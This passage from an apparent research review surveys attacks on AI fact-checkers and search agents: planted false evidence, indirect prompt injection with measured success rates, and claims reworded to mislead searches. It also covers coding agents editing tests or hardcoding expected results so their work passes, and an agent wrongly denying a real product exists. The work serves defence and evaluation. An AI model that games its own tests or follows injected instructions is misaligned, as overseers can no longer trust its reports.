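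These chatbots were recommending products, and nobody had asked them to check whether Apollo-9 was real. An invented name is also an easy case for an attacker because no genuine page mentions it. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by The Star, said manipulation is easiest on niche topics where an AI system has little data. A critic checking a well-known claim would usually find genuine pages alongside the planted ones.

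### An attack on two fact-checkers

Researchers had already tested source poisoning on systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2025) could make such a system give an answer the attacker chose by adding a few passages to a large collection.

He and colleagues then built an attack for fact-checkers, Fact2Fiction, and tested it on two systems that use claim decomposition. InFact, which had won a 2024 competition on real-world claims, writes its questions at the start. DEFAME plans new searches as evidence comes in. The researchers started with 500 AVeriTeC claims and kept only those each system had correctly judged to be supported or refuted, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim had its own store of about 823 texts from a Google search. The researchers added short false texts to the store and ran the system again. Both the fact-checkers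 and the attack used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The table shows the attack success rate (reversed verdicts) and the system fail rate (any wrong verdict).

| Planted texts as a share of the store | DEFAME: reversed | DEFAME: any wrong verdict | InFact: reversed | InFact: any wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| 2% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 54.5% | 74.5% |
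| 4% | 58.4% | 69.9% | 56.6% | 77.7% |
| 8% | 63.6% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 77.0% |

At the 1% level, about eight planted texts per claim reversed 114 of DEFAME's 269 correct verdicts and made another 36 incorrect without reversing them. A few of these verdicts might have changed without an attack, because the model's settings let its answers vary between runs.

The 1% figure understates the scale of the attack. Most of the honest texts in a store have little to do with any particular question, so the planted ones easily ranked highest and made up about 65% of everything DEFAME retrieved. The share was only 25% for InFact, yet slightly more of its verdicts were reversed. DEFAME retrieved just as many planted texts under PoisonedRAG as under Fact2Fiction, but PoisonedRAG reversed only 33.5% of the verdicts, so the texts' content mattered as well as their number.

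Splitting claims into smaller questions had given fact-checkers some protection against PoisonedRAG. He et al. use the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG plants texts that support the claim as a whole, such as one saying that close friends confirm the letter. A fact-checker that splits the claim up may search separately for where the story first appeared, and that search is unlikely to return texts about Connery's friends. Genuine evidence traces the story to Scoopertino, a satirical website, and this one answer can settle the verdict even if planted texts have corrupted some of the others. At the 8% level, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4% of verdicts by a simple system that searched for the whole claim, compared with 42.4% for DEFAME and 45.3% for InFact, which split claims up.

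Fact2Fiction removes most of this protection by predicting the smaller questions and planting texts for each. At the same level, it reversed 65.7% of the simple system's verdicts, only slightly more than for the other two.

The attacker also uses the fact-checker's published reasons, submitting the claim and reading the justification before planting anything. For example, the system rejected a claim that a new food bill in New Zealand banned gardening, explaining that the bill put no restrictions on personal gardening. The attacker then knew exactly which point to contradict. The justification also shows which questions hardly matter, so an attacker with few texts can use them on the others. At the 1% level, spreading the texts evenly over all the questions lowered the reversal rate from 42.4% to 34.6% for DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% for InFact. At 8%, the difference shrank to 3 or 4 percentage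 points, since the attacker then had enough texts to cover all the questions.

A fact-checker could withhold its reasons, but then honest readers could not check them either. Bots that reply to posts on X, such as Grok, already give a verdict with reasons to anyone who asks.

The fact-checker's model made a large difference. When DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o-mini, the 1% attack reversed about 25% of verdicts and the 8% attack about 46%. A better model also helped the attacker. Reversals at the 1% level rose to 50.9% when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted texts and GPT-4o-mini checked the claims. All these models are now about two years old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a fact-checker built today.

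### Newer models as fact-checkers

Few studies have attacked fact-checkers that run on current models. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), found comparatively little research on attacks against AI verification systems, though the amount is rising.

The most direct test comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*. They asked GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to rate 638 claims about politics, health, science, history, celebrities and everyday life as "true", "false", one of three steps in between, or "uncertain". Each claim came with three documents, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all three with false ones.

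The paper compares four ways of reaching a verdict. In the simplest, the model reads everything and answers once. RAFTS first writes an argument for each side, SAFE splits the claim into single facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. On average, the most damaging false documents were copies of real ones with a decisive detail changed, such as a name, date or quantity. The table shows how often each method gave exactly the right rating after reading such copies.

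| Model | Method | No false documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Single answer | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | RAFTS | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | SAFE | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | STEEL | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Single answer | 52.7% | 39.2% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RAFTS | 49.8% | 31.5% | 26.5% | 12.2% |
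| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SAFE | 46.2% | 27.1% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | STEEL | 52.5% | 30.6% | 22.7% | 9.4% |

A single false document among three lowered accuracy in every row. The last column is less informative about a critic's judgement, because a model given no accurate documents can be right only by rejecting everything it reads.

Splitting up claims did not help SAFE, which lost more accuracy than the single answer did, on both models, when one document was false. It protected DEFAME and InFact from PoisonedRAG because each question led to a new search, which the planted texts did not match. Wang, Zhang and colleagues supplied the documents, so SAFE had the same false document for every question.

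The accuracy scores also overstate the damage. They count "false" as an error when the reference rating is "mostly false", so accuracy was only about 50% before any attack. A second measure gives 75 points out of 100 for a rating one step away and none for a rating at the opposite end. On that measure, GPT-5.4's single answers fell from 77 to 70 with one altered document. Even RAFTS, whose accuracy collapsed with GPT-5.4, fell only from 83 to 61, so it must often have moved to a neighbouring rating instead of reversing its verdict. An attacker who wants a false claim to pass as true would need to alter more than one document in three, at least against the simplest method.

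This test also gives the attacker an advantage that few outsiders have, because the altered copies keep the look and apparent origin of the real document. Someone who wants to change a date in a BBC report can publish an altered copy on another site, but can't make the BBC's website serve it.

Other results suggest that newer models are still easy to sway. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5, fabricated evidence for false claims. In the hardest setting, the models lost between 43.8% and 82.5% of their original accuracy, so a model that had been right 90% of the time would have been right about 50% of the time at best.

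Poor evidence can do similar damage even when nobody planted it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 AVeriTeC claims. It was right on 51 when it saw only the claim, on 24 when it also read passages found by a simple word-matching search, and on 55 when it read the annotators' evidence. The claims come from published fact-checks, many of which Claude may have seen in training, so 51 probably overstates how well it would judge unfamiliar claims without evidence. Most of the drop to 24 could also be abstentions rather than wrong verdicts. Even so, the model knew most of the answers and stopped giving many of them after reading weak passages, a weakness that someone able to supply worse passages could exploit.

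### What makes false pages persuasive

Studies of product recommendations cover many more current models. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SearchGEO, in which 13 models answered 44 questions about health, finance, legal services and consumer technology. The attacker wanted each answer to recommend a particular brand. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with planted ones, for 308 cases per model.

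Over the 264 attacked cases, the attack success rate averaged 13.4% and ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It was 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The kind of planted material affected the success rate as much as the model did.

| Planted material | Average success | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
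| A false summary in the search results, above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that looks like an official or expert source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different kinds that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An expert-looking page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Instructions hidden in a page worked only 0.3% of the time in this test. The successful attacks imitated the signs that a careful person looks for, such as expertise and agreement between sources. They contained no instructions, and the model drew the intended conclusion itself.

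A further experiment on Gemini 3 Flash compared the effect of several pages agreeing with the effect of one page being repeated. Planted evidence succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three, when the pages were distinct and seemed independent. Extra copies of one expert-looking page made little difference. Placing three planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the ten search results also made no significant difference. The model apparently discounted copies but could not tell that three different-looking pages had the same author. Detecting shared authorship is also harder for a critic than detecting copies, because honest sources also differ in style and reach the same conclusion.

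The two most resistant models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that some search results looked coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on information from its training. If so, its resistance would be of little use to a critic checking a claim that its training didn't cover.

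Resistance can also come from excessive suspicion. Chen and colleagues asked both models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. When the search results contained three planted pages about an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and Claude in none. But when the results contained no planted pages, Claude still denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was genuine. A critic with the same habit would accept few planted claims but would also reject many true ones. Claude did not deny genuine products in small tests on another agent program and on ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

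In one part of this study, GPT-5.4-mini acted as a critic and rated the credibility of each final answer from 0 to 1, seeing only the question and the answer. It gave an average of 0.79 to answers that resisted the attack and 0.39 to answers that recommended the attacker's brand. A critic that never read the planted pages could therefore often detect a problem in the answers they had produced. On consumer technology questions, each model also rated its own answers. The models gave their corrupted answers an average of 0.61, while the outside critic gave them 0.30.

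This supports using a separate critic and not showing it the web pages that the judged model has read. The evidence is limited, though. The outside critic may just have marked down unfamiliar brands, which would be unfair to an honest newcomer. GPT-5.4-mini had also written most of the planted material, so it may have been unusually good at recognising it.

### From seeing a false page to recommending a product

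*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the process an agent goes wrong. Its test, HAE-GEO, mixes 770 false pages about invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real ones. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions by searching the collection and choosing which pages to open.

The researchers followed each attempt through five stages:

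- exposure, when the agent sees an invented brand on a planted page or in its search listing
- adoption, when the agent treats the brand as a candidate while it is still working
- verification, when the agent searches for independent information on the brand and opens a new page that the attacker did not plant
- recovery, when an agent that has adopted the brand checks it and drops it
- endorsement, when the final answer presents the brand favourably, even with a phrase as weak as "worth considering"

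An agent can skip stages and go straight from exposure to endorsement without checking anything. Most of the agents that recommended an invented brand did roughly that.

The test also varies how well supported the false claim looks, while keeping the number of planted pages the same. At the first level, pages such as personal posts just assert that the product is good. At the second, the same claim appears in a buying guide, ranking or review. At the third, it comes with ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback. The next table shows how often agents endorsed an invented brand after seeing it.

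| Agent | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or review | Claim with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |
| Average of all ten agents | 43% | 48% | 51% |

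Eight of the ten agents did worse at the third level than at the first, though several did not decline steadily. The agents' ability to explain what was wrong with the evidence fell much more sharply. GPT-5.5 graded their explanations from 0 to 2, and the average score dropped from 1.02 to 0.33. Bi and colleagues call this pattern the corroboration trap.

The agents obtained independent evidence about an invented brand in only about 2% of the runs in which they had seen one. A prompt that warned them about false pages raised this to 17% at every level, yet endorsements still rose from 28.6% at the first level to 38.6% at the third. In very few runs, agents both adopted an invented brand and checked it. With the warning, they recovered in 9 of 11 such runs at the first level and in 8 of 12 at the other two combined. These numbers are too small to show that corroboration makes recovery harder,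 but they suggest that checking usually works when agents do it.

Searching more also helped two of the agents, which endorsed fewer invented brands when they could run their own searches than when they had to answer at once from the pages from a single search. An attacker has more chances to mislead an agent that reads more pages, but here the benefit of looking further was greater. The agents did not become much better at recognising bad evidence, so they may have found more real products to recommend without working out which pages were false.

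Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 30% to 52% of these HAE-GEO runs, whereas the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did what the attacker wanted in SearchGEO. Differences between the tests could explain this. HAE-GEO leaves out runs in which the agent saw no invented brand, and it counts lukewarm mentions as failures by the agent. It also covers only shopping, where recommending an unknown brand is less risky than in health or finance. A perfect score on one set of planted pages is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a different set.

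### What carries over to critics

A shopping agent has to name a product, and an invented one with good reviews looks like a reasonable answer. A critic starts with a definite claim to check, can look for evidence against it, and can decline to give a verdict. If the agents in HAE-GEO failed mainly because they did not check, a critic might do considerably better with the same pages. But DEFAME and InFact were built for checking, and a handful of planted texts still reversed more than 40% of their verdicts. Critics are also likely to be vulnerable to false agreement, because they must judge whether their sources are independent, just as shopping agents must.

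All these success rates assume that the planted material reaches the critic. In SearchGEO, the first search always returned the attacker's pages. HAE-GEO counts only runs in which the agent saw a planted page. The stores in Fact2Fiction ranked texts by how closely their meaning matched the query, regardless of the site's reputation. On the live web, an outsider has to compete with established sites for a place in the results, and a search company may remove the page. If, for example, planted pages reached the critic for 10% of targeted claims and reversed the verdict in 40% of those cases, only 4% of the targeted verdicts would be reversed. Nobody has measured how often planted pages reach fact-checkers, and the rate probably varies a great deal from claim to claim.

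Apollo-9, a fake wristband, reached real chatbots through ordinary web search because there was nothing else to find about it. This suggests that planted evidence would succeed more often when little else has been written about a subject, as with little-known people, small companies or events of the last few hours. Critics also most need to search when checking claims about these subjects, as Badshah and colleagues' results on little-known people and works suggest. A critic could safely ignore a strange web page about the boiling point of water because it already knows the answer, but it has no such knowledge about a company founded last month.

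Someone making a false claim has another advantage over a marketer, who must guess what shoppers will ask, because they know the claim's exact wording in advance. They can publish supporting pages and wait until these appear in search results before making the claim. If the critic is a public fact-checker, they can also test the claim on it beforehand and read the reasons it gives.

An attacker may be able to keep a critic from reaching the right verdict without convincing it of a false one. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested question-answering agents against an attacker that planted a single document and revised its approach over several rounds, while the agents received descriptions of earlier attacks. Without an attack, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly. Across the conditions tested over three rounds, its accuracy fell to between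 9% and 21%, but it adopted the planted falsehood in only 6% to 24% of cases. In many cases, it neither answered correctly nor adopted the falsehood.

For a fact-checker, the equivalent is a verdict of "not enough information". In Fact2Fiction, at the 1% level, 13% to 19% of correct verdicts changed to that or to "conflicting evidence", in addition to those that were reversed. Abstaining is the right response when a critic can't tell which sources are honest, and it prevents the critic from endorsing a lie. But it also leaves a false claim uncorrected, which may be all that the person who made it wanted.

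## Hidden instructions, steered searches and forged test results

Planting pages of false evidence takes some effort, because they have to reach the critic and look credible. An attacker can instead hide an instruction in text the critic will read, or word a claim so that the critic searches for the wrong thing. A coding agent may also be able to tamper with the tests meant to check its work.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

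A language model reads its rules, its task and its search results as one continuous text. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, describe the input of an agent with tools in roughly this form:

x = Γ(C_rules, C_user, C_agent, C_env)

C_rules holds the developer's instructions, C_user the user's request, C_agent the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and C_env everything from outside, such as web pages and emails. The function Γ joins these parts into a single sequence, x, from which the model chooses its next step. Labels usually mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but the model can still get this wrong. Databases had a similar weakness when programs pasted users' text straight into commands. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no full equivalent of that separation.

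In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the problem as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text where the model will read it instead of prompting the model directly. They demonstrated data theft and other attacks on systems already in use.

For a critic, C_env includes the search results and the answer or program it is judging, so the judged party can attempt an injection even if the critic has no tools. Running the code does not entirely prevent this. In *INFUSE* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues planted instructions in several places, including the text that programs print as they run. A critic that runs the judged program and reads everything it prints may therefore be reading text that the judged party wrote. If the critic receives only "pass" or "fail", that result cannot contain an instruction.

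### How often injections succeed

Most measurements of prompt injection come from agents that carry out tasks, not from critics. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which participants attacked 13 models without knowing which was which. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. An attack succeeded if the text made the agent take a particular harmful action and the agent's final message gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked for the action and a model graded the message.

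The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

Some of the scenarios resembled a critic's work, such as reviewing a proposed code change. The requirement to hide the attack matters less for a critic, because a verdict changed by an injection looks like any other verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also hid it in 8.5%, so 16% may be the better guide to how often an injection would sway a critic running on that model. But the attackers could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Few real attackers know that much, and Dziemian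 and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single exchange.

An attacker who can keep trying does much better than the success rate per attempt suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios, and attacks kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, from figures Anthropic published in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts.

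If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 40 would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks nearly every time and was weak against others. An attacker who can submit work to a critic repeatedly has time to find those weaknesses.

The attacker may also be able to practise on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Keeping the critic's model secret therefore gives little protection against someone who can beat a strong model.

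Tests from later in 2026 gave very different attack success rates. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw, the program for running AI agents, on a real server with working email, chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet, and tried 169 attacks on each of five models. Instructions posted in group chats always succeeded. The model may be only partly at fault, because the software around it can present a stranger's message as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models long tasks on a computer and measured an average attack success rate of 19.6%, but many of the models were small or several years old.

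In a test that Anthropic commissioned and the company Trajectory Labs ran, no injection succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The test used 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, or 720 attempts per model, on the versions available in July 2026. The next table compares the results for agents without an added monitor or filter.

| Test | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models from 2025 | 0.5% to 8.5% |
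| Zhao and colleagues | Five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 19 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 | 3.2% to 41.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The tests use different attacks, tasks and definitions of success, so a higher rate in one row does not mean that the models in that row are weaker. For example, Zhao and colleagues attacked each model with prepared material, whereas the competition's figures include every failed experiment by a beginner.

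Anthropic's result also has limits. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode or to the newer models. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not ten independent tests, so it is safer to count scenarios. No attack succeeded in any of the 72 scenarios, which is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that got past auto mode.

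Resistance to prompt injection seems to be improving, at least in Anthropic's models. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary from September, describes a further improvement in Fable 5.1.

### Orders and evidence

False evidence can still mislead a model that is better at resisting hidden instructions. In SearchGEO, the test in which attackers tried to make search agents recommend a brand, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases, while the strongest false-evidence attack succeeded in 37.2%.

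A developer can train a model to ignore any instruction in a search result, because the model loses nothing useful by ignoring it. The model can't ignore the factual content in the same way, since that is what it searched for, so it has to judge whether that content is true.

The contrast comes from recommendations rather than verdicts, and the injections in SearchGEO may have been weaker than those of a determined attacker. In the competition, people could watch how a model responded and try again. The 0.3% figure is therefore evidence that prepared instructions rarely work on recent search agents, but an attacker who adapts might do better. Even so, a developer who tests a critic only for obedience to hidden instructions could wrongly conclude that it is safe to let it search the web, when false pages would still mislead it.

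### Claims worded to mislead the search

The wording of a claim affects the search for evidence, and *DECEIVE-AFC* measures how much an attacker can gain from that. An automated system reworded 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true, to try to make a fact-checker give the wrong verdict. Each new version had to keep the original's factual meaning, so software compared the two. People reviewed the borderline cases and checked whether the new wording was still readable.

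The system practised on a version of GPT-4o with web search, then tried its reworded claims on three purpose-built fact-checkers, including DEFAME, which Fact2Fiction also attacked. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Fact-checker | Original claims | Reworded claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, used for practice | 90.5% | 57.4% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% |
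| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% |

Guessing would give about 50% on these claims, so rewording left DEFAME and LEMMA little better than chance. The attacker didn't need to know how they worked. When the researchers switched off the check on meaning during practice, slightly more verdicts changed, but valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1% because so many of the new claims no longer meant the same as the originals.

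Cruder changes to the text, such as misspellings and lookalike characters, succeeded against the three fact-checkers in 4% to 12% of cases, compared with 19% to 31% for the reworded claims. A filter that rejects strange spelling would therefore miss the reworded claims, which do more damage.

Rewording a claim may do damage partly because the critic's search no longer finds a published fact-check. GPT-4o did so well on the original claims because it often found one that repeated the claim and gave a verdict. Without it, the critic would have to work from weaker evidence. If so, rewording would do less harm on new claims that no fact-checker has covered, although the critic would also be less accurate on those claims to begin with.

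The experiment does not separate how rewording a claim affects the search from how it affects the model's reading of the results. An awkwardly worded claim can lead a critic to a wrong verdict even when the critic has the right evidence. Some verdicts may also have changed by chance, since a critic can give different verdicts on identical requests. The final check on meaning allowed small shifts, so a few of the "wrong" verdicts could be defensible given the new wording.

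The figures also combine two kinds of error, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. The drop in accuracy therefore does not show how well somebody would do at spreading a false claim or at discrediting a true one.

A reader would have trouble noticing the attack from the critic's explanation. The critic's written reasons changed much more after successful attacks than after failed ones, but they were still coherent and relevant to the claim. Only someone who had also seen the verdict on the original wording could notice the change.

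A critic that judges an answer to a question can partly avoid this problem by basing its first search on the question alone, as TALE does. A claim posted on social media comes without a separate question, so the critic has to work out what the claim asserts, and the person who wrote it can make that harder.

### Where a test result comes from

A critic that runs code to check an agent's work needs an environment the agent could not have tampered with. A coding agent's report that all the tests passed is unverified, even if a real program produced the result. Rerunning the tests in the agent's working folder is better, but the agent may have changed the tests, the settings or other software that the tests rely on. Researchers who audited AI benchmark graders found that some could pass an agent that had not done the task.

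The agent can also produce misleading test results by accident. While repairing a program, it might install a missing component and forget to include it in the finished work. The tests would then pass on the agent's machine but fail on machines that lack the component.

A fresh environment removes these influences. The critic starts from a clean copy of the project, adds only the changes the agent submitted, and uses its own copies of the tests and settings. It also records the results where the submitted program can't reach them. Nguyen and colleagues do something similar, starting each run of their experiments in a new, isolated environment with a locked main file system and limited network access.

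Suppose an agent has to repair a program that calculates postage, and the project has 20 tests. The agent's version gets two prices wrong, so the agent edits the tests for those prices to expect the wrong amounts. The program then passes all 20 tests in the agent's folder, but it passes only 18 in a fresh environment with the original tests, so the critic sees the fault.

Now suppose the agent leaves the tests alone but writes a program that stores the 20 expected prices. The program passes every test in the fresh environment too, because that environment only protects the results from tampering, and these results are accurate. To expose the program, the critic needs its own tests with parcels the agent has never seen, which are harder to pass without solving the problem.

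An agent can learn about private tests from the critic's feedback. Each submission reveals very little if the critic reports only whether the whole set passed, but if it reports which parcel failed and the expected price, the agent can store that price as well and try again. Detailed feedback is useful to an honest programmer, so a critic may need one set of tests for giving advice and another for the final decision.

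Both measures can also cause false alarms. A private test may require something that the request never mentioned, such as an exact setting name. A clean environment may lack a component that the project needs. The critic can detect some of these problems by first running its tests on the original program. Tests of features that already worked should pass, and tests of the reported fault should fail. If the results differ from this pattern, the problem may be in the tests or the environment rather than the agent's work.

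A critic sometimes has to judge what an agent did to a particular computer. A clean copy of that computer lacks the evidence unless someone replays the agent's actions on it, as in *AJ-Bench*. Nguyen and colleagues inspect the original environment for signs such as altered files before deleting it, and separately have a model read the record of the agent's actions. The inspection found successful attacks in 15.4% of runs and the model in 19.6%. The difference does not show which was more accurate, because the model could count a run in which the injection affected the agent's decisions but left none of the signs the inspection checked for. In either case, the critic should use its own inspection programs and a record that the agent cannot edit.

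## Whether cited evidence makes people trust a critique too much

Even a critic with tamper-proof tests and records can mislead the person who reads its verdict. People often make the final decision, as when a programmer acts on a code review or raters decide whether an AI-written note appears on X. Tools can make a critic's remaining mistakes more convincing, but they can also help readers catch those mistakes by providing evidence to check the verdict against. OpenAI has warned that programmers may rely too heavily on a clean report from its code reviewer.

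*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested how people use a critic that searches the web. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference. The critic, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people, splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence, selects quotes, explains what they show and gives a verdict. A program checks that each quote matches the search results word for word.

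The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and the researchers did not select them for fact-checking skill. Without the critic, 475 raters gave the right verdict 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the critic's 87.7%.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues improved on the critic's results by having people judge only the sentences where its confidence was low. They ran the critic 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted replies and took the most common verdict. The critic's confidence was the share of the remaining replies that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining replies gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 0.61. People judged every sentence with a confidence of 0.62 or less, and the critic's verdicts were final for the rest.

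Human raters judged 280 of the sentences. The critic was right on 60.5% of these, and the raters' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts corrected a net total of about 30 sentences, raising accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, raters also saw the critic's search results and selected quotes, and the combined accuracy of the critic and raters reached 91.3%.

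The method works only if low confidence means a mistake is more likely. Web search can make a model's stated confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, but here the agreement between repeated runs was fairly well calibrated. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences. Some of the later improvement may also come from practice, because people could take part more than once.

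### What the raters saw

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help works best by dividing new sessions among ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the critic's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows the results for the 280 uncertain sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from working without help.

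| What raters saw | Accuracy when the critic was right | Accuracy when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (higher) | about 45% (lower) |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% (higher) | lower |
| Overall verdict and confidence | higher | lower |
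| Overall verdict alone | higher | no clear change |
| Search results alone | no clear change | no clear change |
| Two arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%, given that the critic was right on 60.5% of the sentences. Seeing the critic's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the critic was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, since raters without help were right 67.3% of the time.

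Search results and quotes were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Raters who saw quotes without a verdict had to decide for themselves what the quotes showed. Every kind of help made raters slower. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the critic's reasoning and verdicts.

The case against showing reasoning and verdicts together is stronger than the case for showing only quotes. In direct comparisons, quotes did significantly better than the verdict with confidence and the two opposing arguments, but not significantly better than the other kinds of help. This result applies to sentences on which the critic was unsure, and when it was more confident, some fuller versions of its output helped more than quotes did. Trusting a verdict is not always a mistake, since someone who copied all the critic's verdicts would have been right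 87.7% of the time.

The 64.0% in the table also does not show that people can resist bad evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the critic's verdict was right, and a critic can reach a wrong verdict from good quotes. Most of the errors that Pavlíček and colleagues found in their small stores were of this kind. Raters may have read some of the quotes better than the critic did.

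The benefit also disappeared as the raters improved. In a third round, raters without help were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences. Quotes no longer made a clear difference, and the critic's full output lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Combining the critic's confident verdicts with the raters' majority verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotes. By then, nearly all the improvement over the critic alone came from sending uncertain cases to raters rather than from showing them its evidence.

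### Explanations and evidence

Other experiments give mixed results on explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

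People given the model's explanations accepted more of the details and caught fewer errors. People given paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate, though the full article may be better for complex details. But Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every detail, even the false ones, so its explanations were closer to an advocate's argument than to a critic's assessment, although it sometimes pointed out the error anyway.

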